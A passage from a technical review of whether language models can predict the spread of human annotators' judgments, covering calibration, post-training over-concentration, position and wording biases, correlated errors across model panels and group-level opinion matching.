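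Larger models were usually better, but size helped less with predicting disagreement than with predicting majority labels. Across 30 combinations of task and prompt, accuracy on the majority label rose with size in 87% of cases, the correlation for disagreement rose in 73%, and closeness on divided items improved in 57%. The trend reversed for negative emotions. When the chat models answered directly without examples, the correlation for disagreement was 0.444 for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and 0.208 for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The five sizes came from several model families, so some of these differences may not be due to size.

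### Small models trained on human votes

Ni and colleagues also trained two small text classifiers, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the human shares. They trained each on 2,000 items per dataset, or 1,250 for chatbot preferences. The table shows the better of the two classifiers and the best of 30 language-model settings that used stated shares. The best of the 30 was chosen on the test items themselves, which favors the language models.

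| Task | Correlation: classifier | Correlation: language model | Distance, random: classifier | Distance, random: language model | Distance, divided: classifier | Distance, divided: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.269 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Hate speech | 0.554 | 0.461 | 0.115 | 0.135 | 0.246 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Positive emotion | 0.336 | 0.274 | 0.178 | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.178 |
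| Negative emotion | 0.530 | 0.444 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.153 | 0.159 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.289 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.230 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The language models beat the classifiers on randomly sampled chatbot preferences and on divided hate-speech posts. (The two ranges are due to an inconsistency between the published tables.) The preference result is meaningful because the classifiers learned almost nothing about which pairs of replies would divide people, although the language models' correlation of 0.23 is also weak. The hate-speech result is much less meaningful. The share of "yes" answers on every divided post is between one third and two thirds, so always guessing 50% would never be off by more than 0.167, and the best language model did no better than that.

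The divided items are also a flawed test because the researchers selected them based on a handful of votes. If 80% of people would call a post hateful, five annotators still split three to two about a quarter of the time. In those cases, a perfect predictor would give 80% and be scored as off by at least 20 points, while a model that always predicts close to 50% would appear more accurate. Results on the random items are a better guide to how a model would do on a whole dataset.

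### Choosing among 28 emotions

Reducing emotions to yes/no questions makes the task easier. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept all 28 GoEmotions categories (27 emotions and "neutral"). They also used EmoBank, a set of English sentences that readers rated from 1 to 5 for pleasantness, excitement and dominance. They took 2,000 texts from each dataset and collected 40 responses per text from each of four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B), with ten responses at each of four sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 640,000 responses.

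The comparison model is a version of RoBERTa that a third party had trained on GoEmotions. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence (base-2 logarithms) from the human votes and the rank correlation between the entropies of the model's and the annotators' distributions.

| Model | Divergence from votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
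| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

Some of this divergence is noise, since each text had only three to five annotators. Even a perfect predictor would have an average divergence of about 0.19 from three votes if people were evenly split among three emotions, and about 0.39 if they were evenly split among six. The sample also overrepresents texts that divide people. No two annotators chose the same emotion on a quarter of the sampled texts, compared with 6.3% of the full dataset.

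Noise in the votes cannot explain the difference between the language models and RoBERTa, because both were compared with the same votes. The difference was also large on texts where annotators were unanimous. RoBERTa's divergence on those texts was 0.10, while the language models' ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. A perfect predictor would score about 0.10 there if the true split were 80/20. RoBERTa's advantage may be somewhat inflated if the sample includes texts it was trained on.

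Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the models were told to select every emotion that applied. If all the annotators choose "joy" and a model always answers "joy" and "excitement", the divergence is 0.31 even though the model found the right emotion. Summed over all 28 categories, the models' rates exceeded the human rates by about 1.0 emotions per text for Llama, 0.8 for Claude, 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.1 for Qwen. Qwen also had the lowest divergence, followed by GPT-5.4-mini.

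Repeated sampling probably made the results worse as well. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen's divergence from 0.547 to 0.454, but it lowered the divergence only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini, whose entropy correlation was about 0.21 at both temperatures. At temperature 0 the repeated answers are nearly identical, so most of GPT-5.4-mini's information about disagreement must have come from naming several emotions in one answer, and sampling added very little.

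Inoshita and colleagues sampled answers from the models rather than asking them to state shares. On yes/no questions from the same dataset, asking Llama 3.3 70B for a share instead of sampling cut the distance by a quarter to a third and raised the correlation for disagreement from near zero to 0.13–0.41. The low correlations for entropy are therefore better evidence against sampling from these models than against the models' ability to estimate how people disagree. Neither experiment tested whether a model can state sensible shares for 28 emotions at once.

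### Emotions with telltale words

Agreement varied widely between emotions. For each one, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the model's rate with the human rate across texts. The correlations were 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.51 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.18 for realization. Grateful people often write "thanks", while approval may be apparent only from context.

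The researchers scored each emotion's "lexical transparency" by averaging two measures: how similar the emotion's name is in meaning to the texts labeled with it, and how many of those texts contain a word that a published dictionary links to the emotion. Across the 28 categories, the score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with agreement between models and people. The link is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained, and dictionary words alone did not reliably predict agreement.

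Annotators also find it easier to label an emotion that is signaled by obvious words, so their votes are less noisy and any predictor will correlate with them better. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how much annotators agree with each other. The contrast is similar in EmoBank, where the models' ratings of how pleasant a sentence was correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67, while their ratings of excitement and dominance correlated at 0.19 to 0.34.

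On EmoBank, a model can also get a low average error by keeping its ratings close to the middle of the scale, as Qwen did. Its error was the smallest, at 0.41 points on the five-point scale, but its ratings varied about half as much as the human ones and had the lowest correlation with people's ratings of pleasantness. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger error of 0.51 but ranked the sentences much better. On GoEmotions, Qwen similarly favored "neutral", while the other three models overused "disapproval".

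### What simple correction achieved

Inoshita and colleagues tried to correct the GoEmotions distributions with three standard methods: temperature scaling, bias correction (subtracting each emotion's average error) and isotonic regression (with a separate map for each emotion). They fitted each method on 1,600 texts with human votes and tested it on the other 400, rotating which texts were held out.

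| Divergence from votes | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12 to 14% for three models but increased it slightly for Qwen. For those three, the divergence fell on only 62 to 64% of texts, and every corrected model remained far above RoBERTa's 0.299. None of these methods can correct distributions that rank the texts in the wrong order for a given emotion.

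A researcher who already has several human votes on each of 1,600 texts might do better to train a small classifier on them than to correct a language model's output. Ni and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 texts, and these beat all the language models on the three emotion tasks. Correction makes more sense when there are far fewer labeled texts, but Inoshita and colleagues did not test how few would be enough.

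### Confidence and disagreement in newer models

The language models in these two studies are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Evidence on more recent and much stronger models is less direct. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared models' confidence with annotator disagreement on 498 online requests that five people had rated for politeness. It tested Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the open model Gemma 4 31B, and Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text.

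None of the six models was clearly less confident about requests that annotators disagreed about. The correlations between confidence and the standard deviation of the five ratings ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. Only those for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were distinguishable from chance, and these two models were slightly more confident when annotators disagreed more.

The prompt asked for each model's confidence in its own answer, so this result does not show that the models cannot predict disagreement. For both models whose figures Ibrahim and Zaki report, Jev and Opus 5, accuracy was also unrelated to disagreement, so a good estimate of the chance of being right need not follow disagreement. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had the lowest typical calibration errors of the 19 language models in the study, between 0.07 and 0.08 across 15 tasks. Stated confidence therefore worked reasonably well as an estimate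 of accuracy but failed as a substitute for vote shares.

The human measure is also very noisy, because each standard deviation is based on only five ratings. Annotators rated the requests on a 25-point scale, which people may use differently. *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013), which introduced the data, rescaled each annotator's ratings for this reason, but Ibrahim and Zaki used the raw ratings. Some of the "disagreement" may therefore come from people who held similar opinions but chose different numbers. A fairer test would be to ask the same models what share of annotators would call each request polite. At the prices Ibrahim and Zaki paid, this would cost about $3 for Opus 5.

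People's own confidence is also an unreliable sign of disagreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators' confidence correlated at only −0.09 with how far apart their ratings were. In contrast, *Emotion Ratings* (2021) found that when one annotator saw an emotion in a sentence and another did not, the first was usually not very confident.

Results were more encouraging on legal questions. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three law-trained annotators answer 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion applies rules strictly or weighs practical consequences. Annotators and models could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, chose "Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they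 were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers.

The design explains part of this pattern. With only three options, three different answers always include one "Hard to Say", so the models may have been matching an annotator's answer rather than anticipating disagreement. But models and people also tended to agree least on the questions that divided people most. On the five questions where annotators agreed most, two annotators gave the same answer 76 to 81% of the time, and the models matched an annotator 75 to 79% of the time. On the question where annotators agreed least, whether the law should treat everyone identically or correct for disadvantage, the figures were 51% and 48%.

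Changing the wording of a prompt may also reveal which items are contested. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that the answers of several small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, varied more across prompts on texts that divided human coders. Mistral was the exception, and its answers varied less on those texts. Varying the prompt could therefore help a researcher choose which items to send to more annotators, provided that a small set of human votes confirms the pattern for the model in use. Like the legal result, this method shows only which items are likely to be contested, not whether the split is 60/40 or 80/20.

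## Testing the numbers for systematic bias

The same distance from the human votes can have different causes. A model can be 20 points off on a comment because it exaggerates every majority, because it favors the option lettered A, or because the wording of the question affects it differently than it affects people. Averaging over many items reduces random errors, but systematic errors shift the numbers for many items in the same direction and carry over into later calculations. Each kind of systematic error needs its own test, and some of these tests require no human votes.

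### Probabilities too close to 0 and 1

The best-documented bias is over-concentration, which means that a model puts more probability on its top label than people do. Preference training can cause this even when the raters themselves are split. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which training starts from a base model and holds the new model close to it. If $\rho(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best solution is

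$$\rho_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and 60% of raters prefer "yes". In the standard statistical model of preferences, a 60/40 split corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. The probability of "yes" then rises to 0.69 with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$. Xiao and colleagues (2025) call the neglect of less preferred answers "preference collapse", according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

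Later papers usually cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) for the finding that base models' probabilities are fairly well calibrated and that post-training makes the calibration worse. Companies have since stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

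Researchers can still measure the effect of post-training on calibration in open models. On 22,267 factual questions, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that post-training raised the calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264. However, this error compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct, not with the share of people who chose each label.

The best measurement against human shares comes from Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, most of them human response distributions. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a synthetic task about drawing from an urn. On survey questions from many countries, the average Jensen-Shannon divergences were:

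| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Retrained on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

For the last column, Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on many answers drawn from each of a large set of distributions. Training the instruction-tuned models the same way gave the same average divergence across all the tests (0.069), so ordinary post-training had not removed what the models needed to match people. A practical drawback of base models is that, without examples, they put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so the researchers had to rescale the probabilities.

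Other stages of training contribute too. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models to draw answers at random from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. They then measured how far 200 answers were from the target, using total variation distance. For OLMo-2, an open model with a published version from each stage of training, the average distance over five targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training on problems with checkable answers. Another base model sampled no worse after further training on computer code without instructions.

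These drawing tasks measure whether a model can randomize, not whether it matches the shares of people who give each answer. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), post-training made an OLMo-2 model match people less well on two surveys but better on a third. A post-trained model is therefore likely to be over-concentrated, but the effect on a given task still needs to be measured.

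A simple test compares how often two annotators agree with how often two draws from the model's distribution would. If $n_{ik}$ of the $M_i$ annotators of item $i$ chose label $k$, and the model's probability for that label is $q_{ik}$, the two averages are

$$A_{\text{human}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{M_i(M_i-1)}, \qquad A_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k q_{ik}^2.$$

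For the comment that 60 of 100 annotators called toxic, the chance that two annotators agree is 0.52, while a token probability of 0.84 implies 0.73. One comment proves little, but if pairs of annotators agree 70% of the time across 200 comments and the model's average implied agreement is 0.92, the model's probabilities are too concentrated. The human average is unbiased even with two votes per item, so the test works on ordinary datasets with few annotators. Repeating the test within groups of items that have similar model probabilities helps because overconfidence on some items and underconfidence on others can cancel out in the overall average.

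Temperature scaling removes over-concentration only if training has stretched every item's log-odds by the same factor. A temperature of about 4.1 turns 0.84 into 0.60, but it also turns 0.99 into 0.75, which is more than 20 points too low if 97% of people agree on that comment. Temperature scaling also never changes the top label. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and points out that sharpening alone would leave the most likely answer unchanged. It is therefore useful to check whether the model's top label matches the majority as often as the base model's does. If it matches less often, temperature scaling can't correct all of the damage.

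Asking the model to state the share of people who would give each answer avoids much of the problem. On 100 US opinion-survey questions, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 described people, and the pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real responses. When they repeated a sample of these requests 50 times each, 57% got the same answer every time. Asking GPT-4o once for the population's distribution reduced the distance to 0.22. This compares the two methods more fairly than Ni and colleagues did, because their sampling prompt asked what most annotators would say.

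### Option letters, positions and label names

A model that answers multiple-choice questions by letter can favor a particular letter regardless of which option it labels. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Chujie Zheng and colleagues, 2024) identifies this preference as a main cause of unstable answers. The paper's correction method, PriDe, estimates the preference by reordering the options of a few items, then divides it out of the model's probabilities for the remaining items.

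Suppose a model is choosing between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Without any letter preference, it would give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but it doubles the weight of whatever is labeled A. The test is to ask once per rotation, so that each option appears once in every position:

| Order shown (A, B, C) | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
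| Contradiction, entailment, neutral | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Neutral, contradiction, entailment | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The test fails in two ways. The top answer changes to contradiction in the second row, and the letter A receives an average probability of 0.49 instead of a third. Averaging over the rotations nearly recovers the original probabilities. Taking the geometric mean of each column and rescaling recovers them exactly, and so does halving A's weight in any one row. The last method takes a third as much computation, but it works only if the bias toward A is the same on every item.

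In real models, that holds only in part. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) ran the rotation test on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. It proved that the unevenness of the chosen letters, measured as a standard deviation, is exactly the product of the flip rate (the share of questions whose answer changes with the option order) and a measure of how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. PriDe made the chosen letters more even but left the flip rate almost unchanged.

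Multiplying each option's probability in each order by its probability in the reverse order eliminated about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points.

Reordering the options changed the model's answer mostly on questions where its top two options had similar probabilities. If people also disagree on those questions, option order will matter most where a researcher needs the soft label. So even if a letter preference seems harmless on clear questions, that is poor evidence that it is harmless on contested ones.

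Option order affects the strongest models much less when there is a right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law-school admission test changed 0.5 to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25 to 30% of small models' answers. But answers can also be stable because the questions are easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba (2026) that tested four commercial models and detected position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%. Models' agreement with the majority label on ChaosNLI usually falls within that range.

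A model's preference for the first or second position may not carry over from one task to another. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, to compare pairs of political statements in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner 8.8% of the time in one study and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the second statement by 3.6 percentage points in the first study but had almost no lean in the other. Repeating identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so chance explains few of the changes.

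A large sample can also make a trivial preference look serious. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five randomly ordered options 22.1% of the time over 29,580 answers. That rate is reliably above the expected 20%, but it would shift a soft label by only about two percentage points on average.

Stated confidence needs the same test, even when the answer doesn't change. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to tell an original research design from an altered one. On pairs where they chose correctly in both orders, several models reported less confidence when the original came second.

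Label names can also bias a model's answers. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) describes a test for numbered scales. The model rates sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), then rates it again with the numbers reversed, and the researcher translates the second set of answers back to the original scale. If the model answers 4 for the same sentence in both runs, it has rated the sentence positive once and negative once, and is probably biased towards the number itself. For word labels, a researcher can swap in synonyms that annotators would treat as equivalent. A bias towards certain categories, such as the over-prediction of negative emotions that Inoshita and colleagues mention, will remain after the swap because it depends on what the labels mean.

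Randomizing the option order once per item may average out the position preference over the whole dataset, but each item's probability will still be wrong. Full rotation requires as many requests per item as there are options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rotating the scale with repeating one order for models that rate texts on a five-point scale, using ten requests per item. Rotation matched people better in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the models with the strongest position bias, and the other four were inconclusive. It therefore makes sense to run the rotation test on a small sample first and use full rotation only if the answers change.

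### Question wording

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded, so a model's sensitivity to wording is a problem only when it differs from people's. Jang and colleagues cite Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models' response biases differ from the patterns in human surveys. One likely reason is that the wording changes which training texts the prompt resembles, as well as what the question means.

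The full test compares how much the human and model shares change when the question is reworded. Suppose one group of people sees "Is this comment toxic?" and another sees "Would this comment make you want to leave the discussion?" The share of people answering "yes" falls from 60% to 52%, while the model's stated share falls from 65% to 40%. The model's drop of 25 points is 17 points larger than the human drop of eight. With 100 people per wording, the standard error of the human change is seven points for a single comment but about one point for the average over 50 comments.

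A version of this test that needs no human votes uses rewordings that people would almost certainly ignore, such as a minor typo or an extra "please". If these rewordings consistently shift the model's answer, the shift is bias.

Later results suggest that the damage depends on the measure and the task. When Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reworded an inference question for nine models, the accuracy of their majority vote moved only from 72.0 to 72.5%. But in Kim and Kang's experiments, the measured probabilities of the same answers changed greatly with the prompt, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable probabilities. The conversational format also affects confidence. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by a user, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

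Prompt wording also affects some items more than others. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, most of the models were more sensitive to the prompt on texts that two people disagreed on. Subtracting an average wording effect would therefore correct clear items too much and contested ones too little. The models also agreed less with a third person on the contested texts (about 0.66 on average, compared with 0.89 on texts where the first two people agreed).

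A researcher can average over several wordings instead. Jang and colleagues randomized both the phrasing and the option order for their simulated survey respondents, which reduced the total variation distance from the real answers by 21%. The distance was still much larger than when the model was asked once for the whole distribution. Shuffling can also bring answers closer to people's just by making them more uniform, so researchers should check whether an improvement on contested questions also holds on questions where most people agree.

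### Examples that hide disagreement

Prompts often include a few solved examples, and most datasets supply only the majority label for each. Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) warn that such aggregated labels can collapse a model's distribution. If a prompt includes five comments that each split annotators 60/40, their majority labels contain no minority answers. If each comment instead carried the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, the chance of seeing no minority answers would be only 8%. A model that learns from the majority labels therefore gets evidence that the answer is always clear-cut.

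To test for this, a researcher can run the same items with three prompts: one without examples, one with examples that carry majority labels, and one with the same examples labelled with their vote shares. The agreement measure $A_{\text{model}}$ shows whether the examples have sharpened the distribution. If it is 0.75 without examples, 0.88 with majority labels and 0.74 with vote shares, the majority labels caused the sharpening. If it rises equally with both kinds of labels, the choice of examples or the longer prompt more likely explains the rise.

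Better labels do not always fix the problem. Ni and colleagues' examples with vote shares had mixed effects. Sorensen and colleagues gave models a survey respondent's earlier answers and asked for the next one, so the examples contained individual answers and no majority labels. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B had a calibration error of 0.223, compared with 0.015 for its base version, although the two were about equally accurate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override. However, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an error of 0.024.

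Because the researcher writes the prompt, it is better to remove aggregated labels from it than to correct for them afterwards. If vote shares aren't available, leaving out the examples is reasonable for a model that already understands the task.

### Errors that models share

Shared errors limit what pooling can gain, and the effective sample size expresses that limit as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

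$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to $10/(1 + 9 \times 0.39)$, or 2.2, independent models. A hundred such models would be equivalent to 2.5, and no number of them could exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven companies on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, counting any mismatch with the majority label as an error. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Across the three parts of the dataset, the nine models' votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

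These figures don't mean that nine models are equivalent to two people, because people's mismatches with the majority are also correlated. They cluster on the items that divide opinion. When Kohli simulated ten human votes per item, their effective size was only 4.0 to 5.8.

For soft labels, it is better to compare the panel's vote shares with the human shares directly. A single random human vote has an expected squared error of $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$, and the average of $m$ votes has one $m$-th of that. Dividing the single-vote error by the panel's error, both averaged over items, gives the number of human votes that would be equally accurate:

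$$\nu = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(1 - \sum_k \pi_{ik}^2\bigr)}{\sum_i \sum_k (\bar q_{ik} - \pi_{ik})^2}.$$

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, applied this to 32 models, each giving one label per item. The panel was worth 2.3 human votes on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on the task with two explanations. They project that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than four votes on these ChaosNLI tasks. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 votes on 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity.

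Asking for labels is part of the problem. Lail estimated that GPT-5.6 Terra, which stated a whole distribution, was worth about five votes. The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest that one strong model asked for a distribution can be worth more than 32 models asked for labels.

Changing the prompt does little to make errors independent. Reversing the label order or rewording the question left Kohli's effective size on MNLI at about 2.2, and having the models reason first reduced it to 1.9. When Li and colleagues reordered the options, many labels changed, but in 86 of 91 cases the new errors were still more closely related to the other models' errors than random changes would have been. Assigning different expert personas may not help much either. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that agreement between annotations depended more on the model than on the persona.

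Models may share errors because they respond to the same features of a text. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared pairs of chatbot replies. They agreed on the better reply 74% of the time, and on individual qualities such as clarity or detail 88% of the time. This is only indirect evidence of shared errors, because models can agree and be right, and a small group of people showed the same pattern. Models could also share a bias towards some demographic groups' opinions, which averaging across models would not remove.

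Choosing panel members that make different mistakes works better than choosing the most accurate models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them, usually with much weaker models that made different mistakes. In all eight cases they tried, accuracy rose slightly and the panel's vote shares moved closer to the human ones. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so gains on new items may be smaller. Kohli found that estimates of a panel's effective size stabilize after about 200 items, so this test doesn't need many items. Kohli advises caution if the effective size is less than half the number of models.

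### How much a fixed correction can remove

A fixed correction applies one rule to every item, such as subtracting the average error for each label. Li and colleagues' results put a limit on that particular rule. The panel's squared error is the sum of a constant offset and a part that varies from item to item:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert e_i \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar e \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert e_i - \bar e \rVert^2,$$

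where $e_i$ is the vector of errors for item $i$ and $\bar e$ is its average. The offset accounted for 11.3% of the error on MNLI, 4.8% on SNLI and 0.1% on the task with two explanations. Subtracting it would leave almost all of the error in place.

Rules that depend on the score, such as a temperature or a fitted curve, can remove more of the bias. They work well for uniform over-concentration, but they treat all items with the same score alike. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested several such rules on models' confidence that their ratings of texts were close to human ones. A fitted S-shaped curve cut the average calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidences from 0.441 to 0.033. But such curves tended to squeeze the scores into a narrow range around the average accuracy, which made it hard to tell good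 ratings from bad ones by their scores.

Dividing out a model's preference for certain answer letters works if that preference is constant, but flips between close options require repeated requests. Wording effects and shared errors vary too much from item to item for one rule to remove them. The model's own numbers may not help to find the items with the largest errors. On ChaosNLI, Lail found that GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were unrelated both to its stated confidence, which averaged above 90 out of 100, and to the entropy of its predicted distributions.

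## Whose judgments the numbers reflect

A human label distribution describes a particular population, and another population may split differently on the same comment. Suppose the annotators who labeled our comment, 60% of whom called it toxic, came from two equally large groups. In group A, 90% called it toxic, compared with 30% in group B. A model that outputs 60% matches the pooled share exactly but is 30 points off for each group.

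If group $g$ makes up a fraction $w_g$ of the annotators and has a "yes" share of $\pi_g$, the pooled share is

$$\pi = \sum_g w_g\,\pi_g,$$

so it depends on who signed up as well as on what they think. If 80% of the annotators came from group A, the pooled share would be 78% without anyone changing their mind, and the model's 60% would be 18 points too low.

A check against the pooled share also can't show whether a model has the groups right:

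| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Model that ignores the groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model that exaggerates the difference | 100% | 20% | 60% |

This matters to anyone whose users differ from the annotators. A forum whose members mostly belong to group B needs a number near 30%.

### Evidence from opinion surveys

Surveys are a good place to test group-level numbers because pollsters ask thousands of people the same question and record who they are. The first large test was encouraging. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took respondents from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters, and wrote a first-person backstory for each one that listed traits such as race, age, ideology and party. They then had GPT-3 complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and did the same for 2012 and 2020.

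Their method relies on the formula above. Even if some groups wrote far more of the training text than others, drawing the backstories from a representative survey gives the correct total if the model has each group's share right. The model's average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. It was 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020.

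The candidate the model rated more likely matched the respondent's vote 85 to 89% of the time, but the backstories made this fairly easy by including the respondent's party. The match was 97% for strong partisans and only 53 to 62% for independents who leaned toward neither party, where random guessing would get 50%.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research poll questions with those of 60 US demographic groups. When the prompt didn't specify a group to answer as, every model's answers were further from those of the US population than any of the 60 groups' answers were. The base models were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthier people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually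 brought its answers closer to that group's, but by about the same amount for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar skew between countries. One of Anthropic's models answered 2,556 questions from international surveys, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming a country in the prompt could make the model overstate how common an opinion was there. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. Translating the questions into Russian did not make the model's answers most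 similar to those of Russians.

All three studies used token probabilities, which probably made the models in the last two look worse than they were. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, steered five models toward particular groups and compared ways of getting each model's distribution of answers. GPT-4's token probabilities had an average total variation distance of 0.550 from the real answers, worse than the 0.363 of a uniform distribution. The distributions GPT-4 wrote out directly had a distance of 0.229.

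A very concentrated distribution tends to match groups whose members mostly agree, so ranking groups by their similarity to it may partly reflect how much each group's members agree. The skew toward certain groups could still be real.

Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the groups' answers on two of the datasets. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. They don't find GPT-4's lower distance very reassuring, because people are known to be poor at guessing what the other political party thinks.

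Every model except GPT-3.5 improved when the prompt included the group's actual answers to the five most similar questions as well as the group's name. Adding these answers also reduced stereotyping. In a survey about books, models told only to answer as Democrats gave "very likely to read" an average share of 25%, compared with 12% among real Democrats. The gap was much smaller when the prompt included the real answers.

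### Prompting and fine-tuning since 2025

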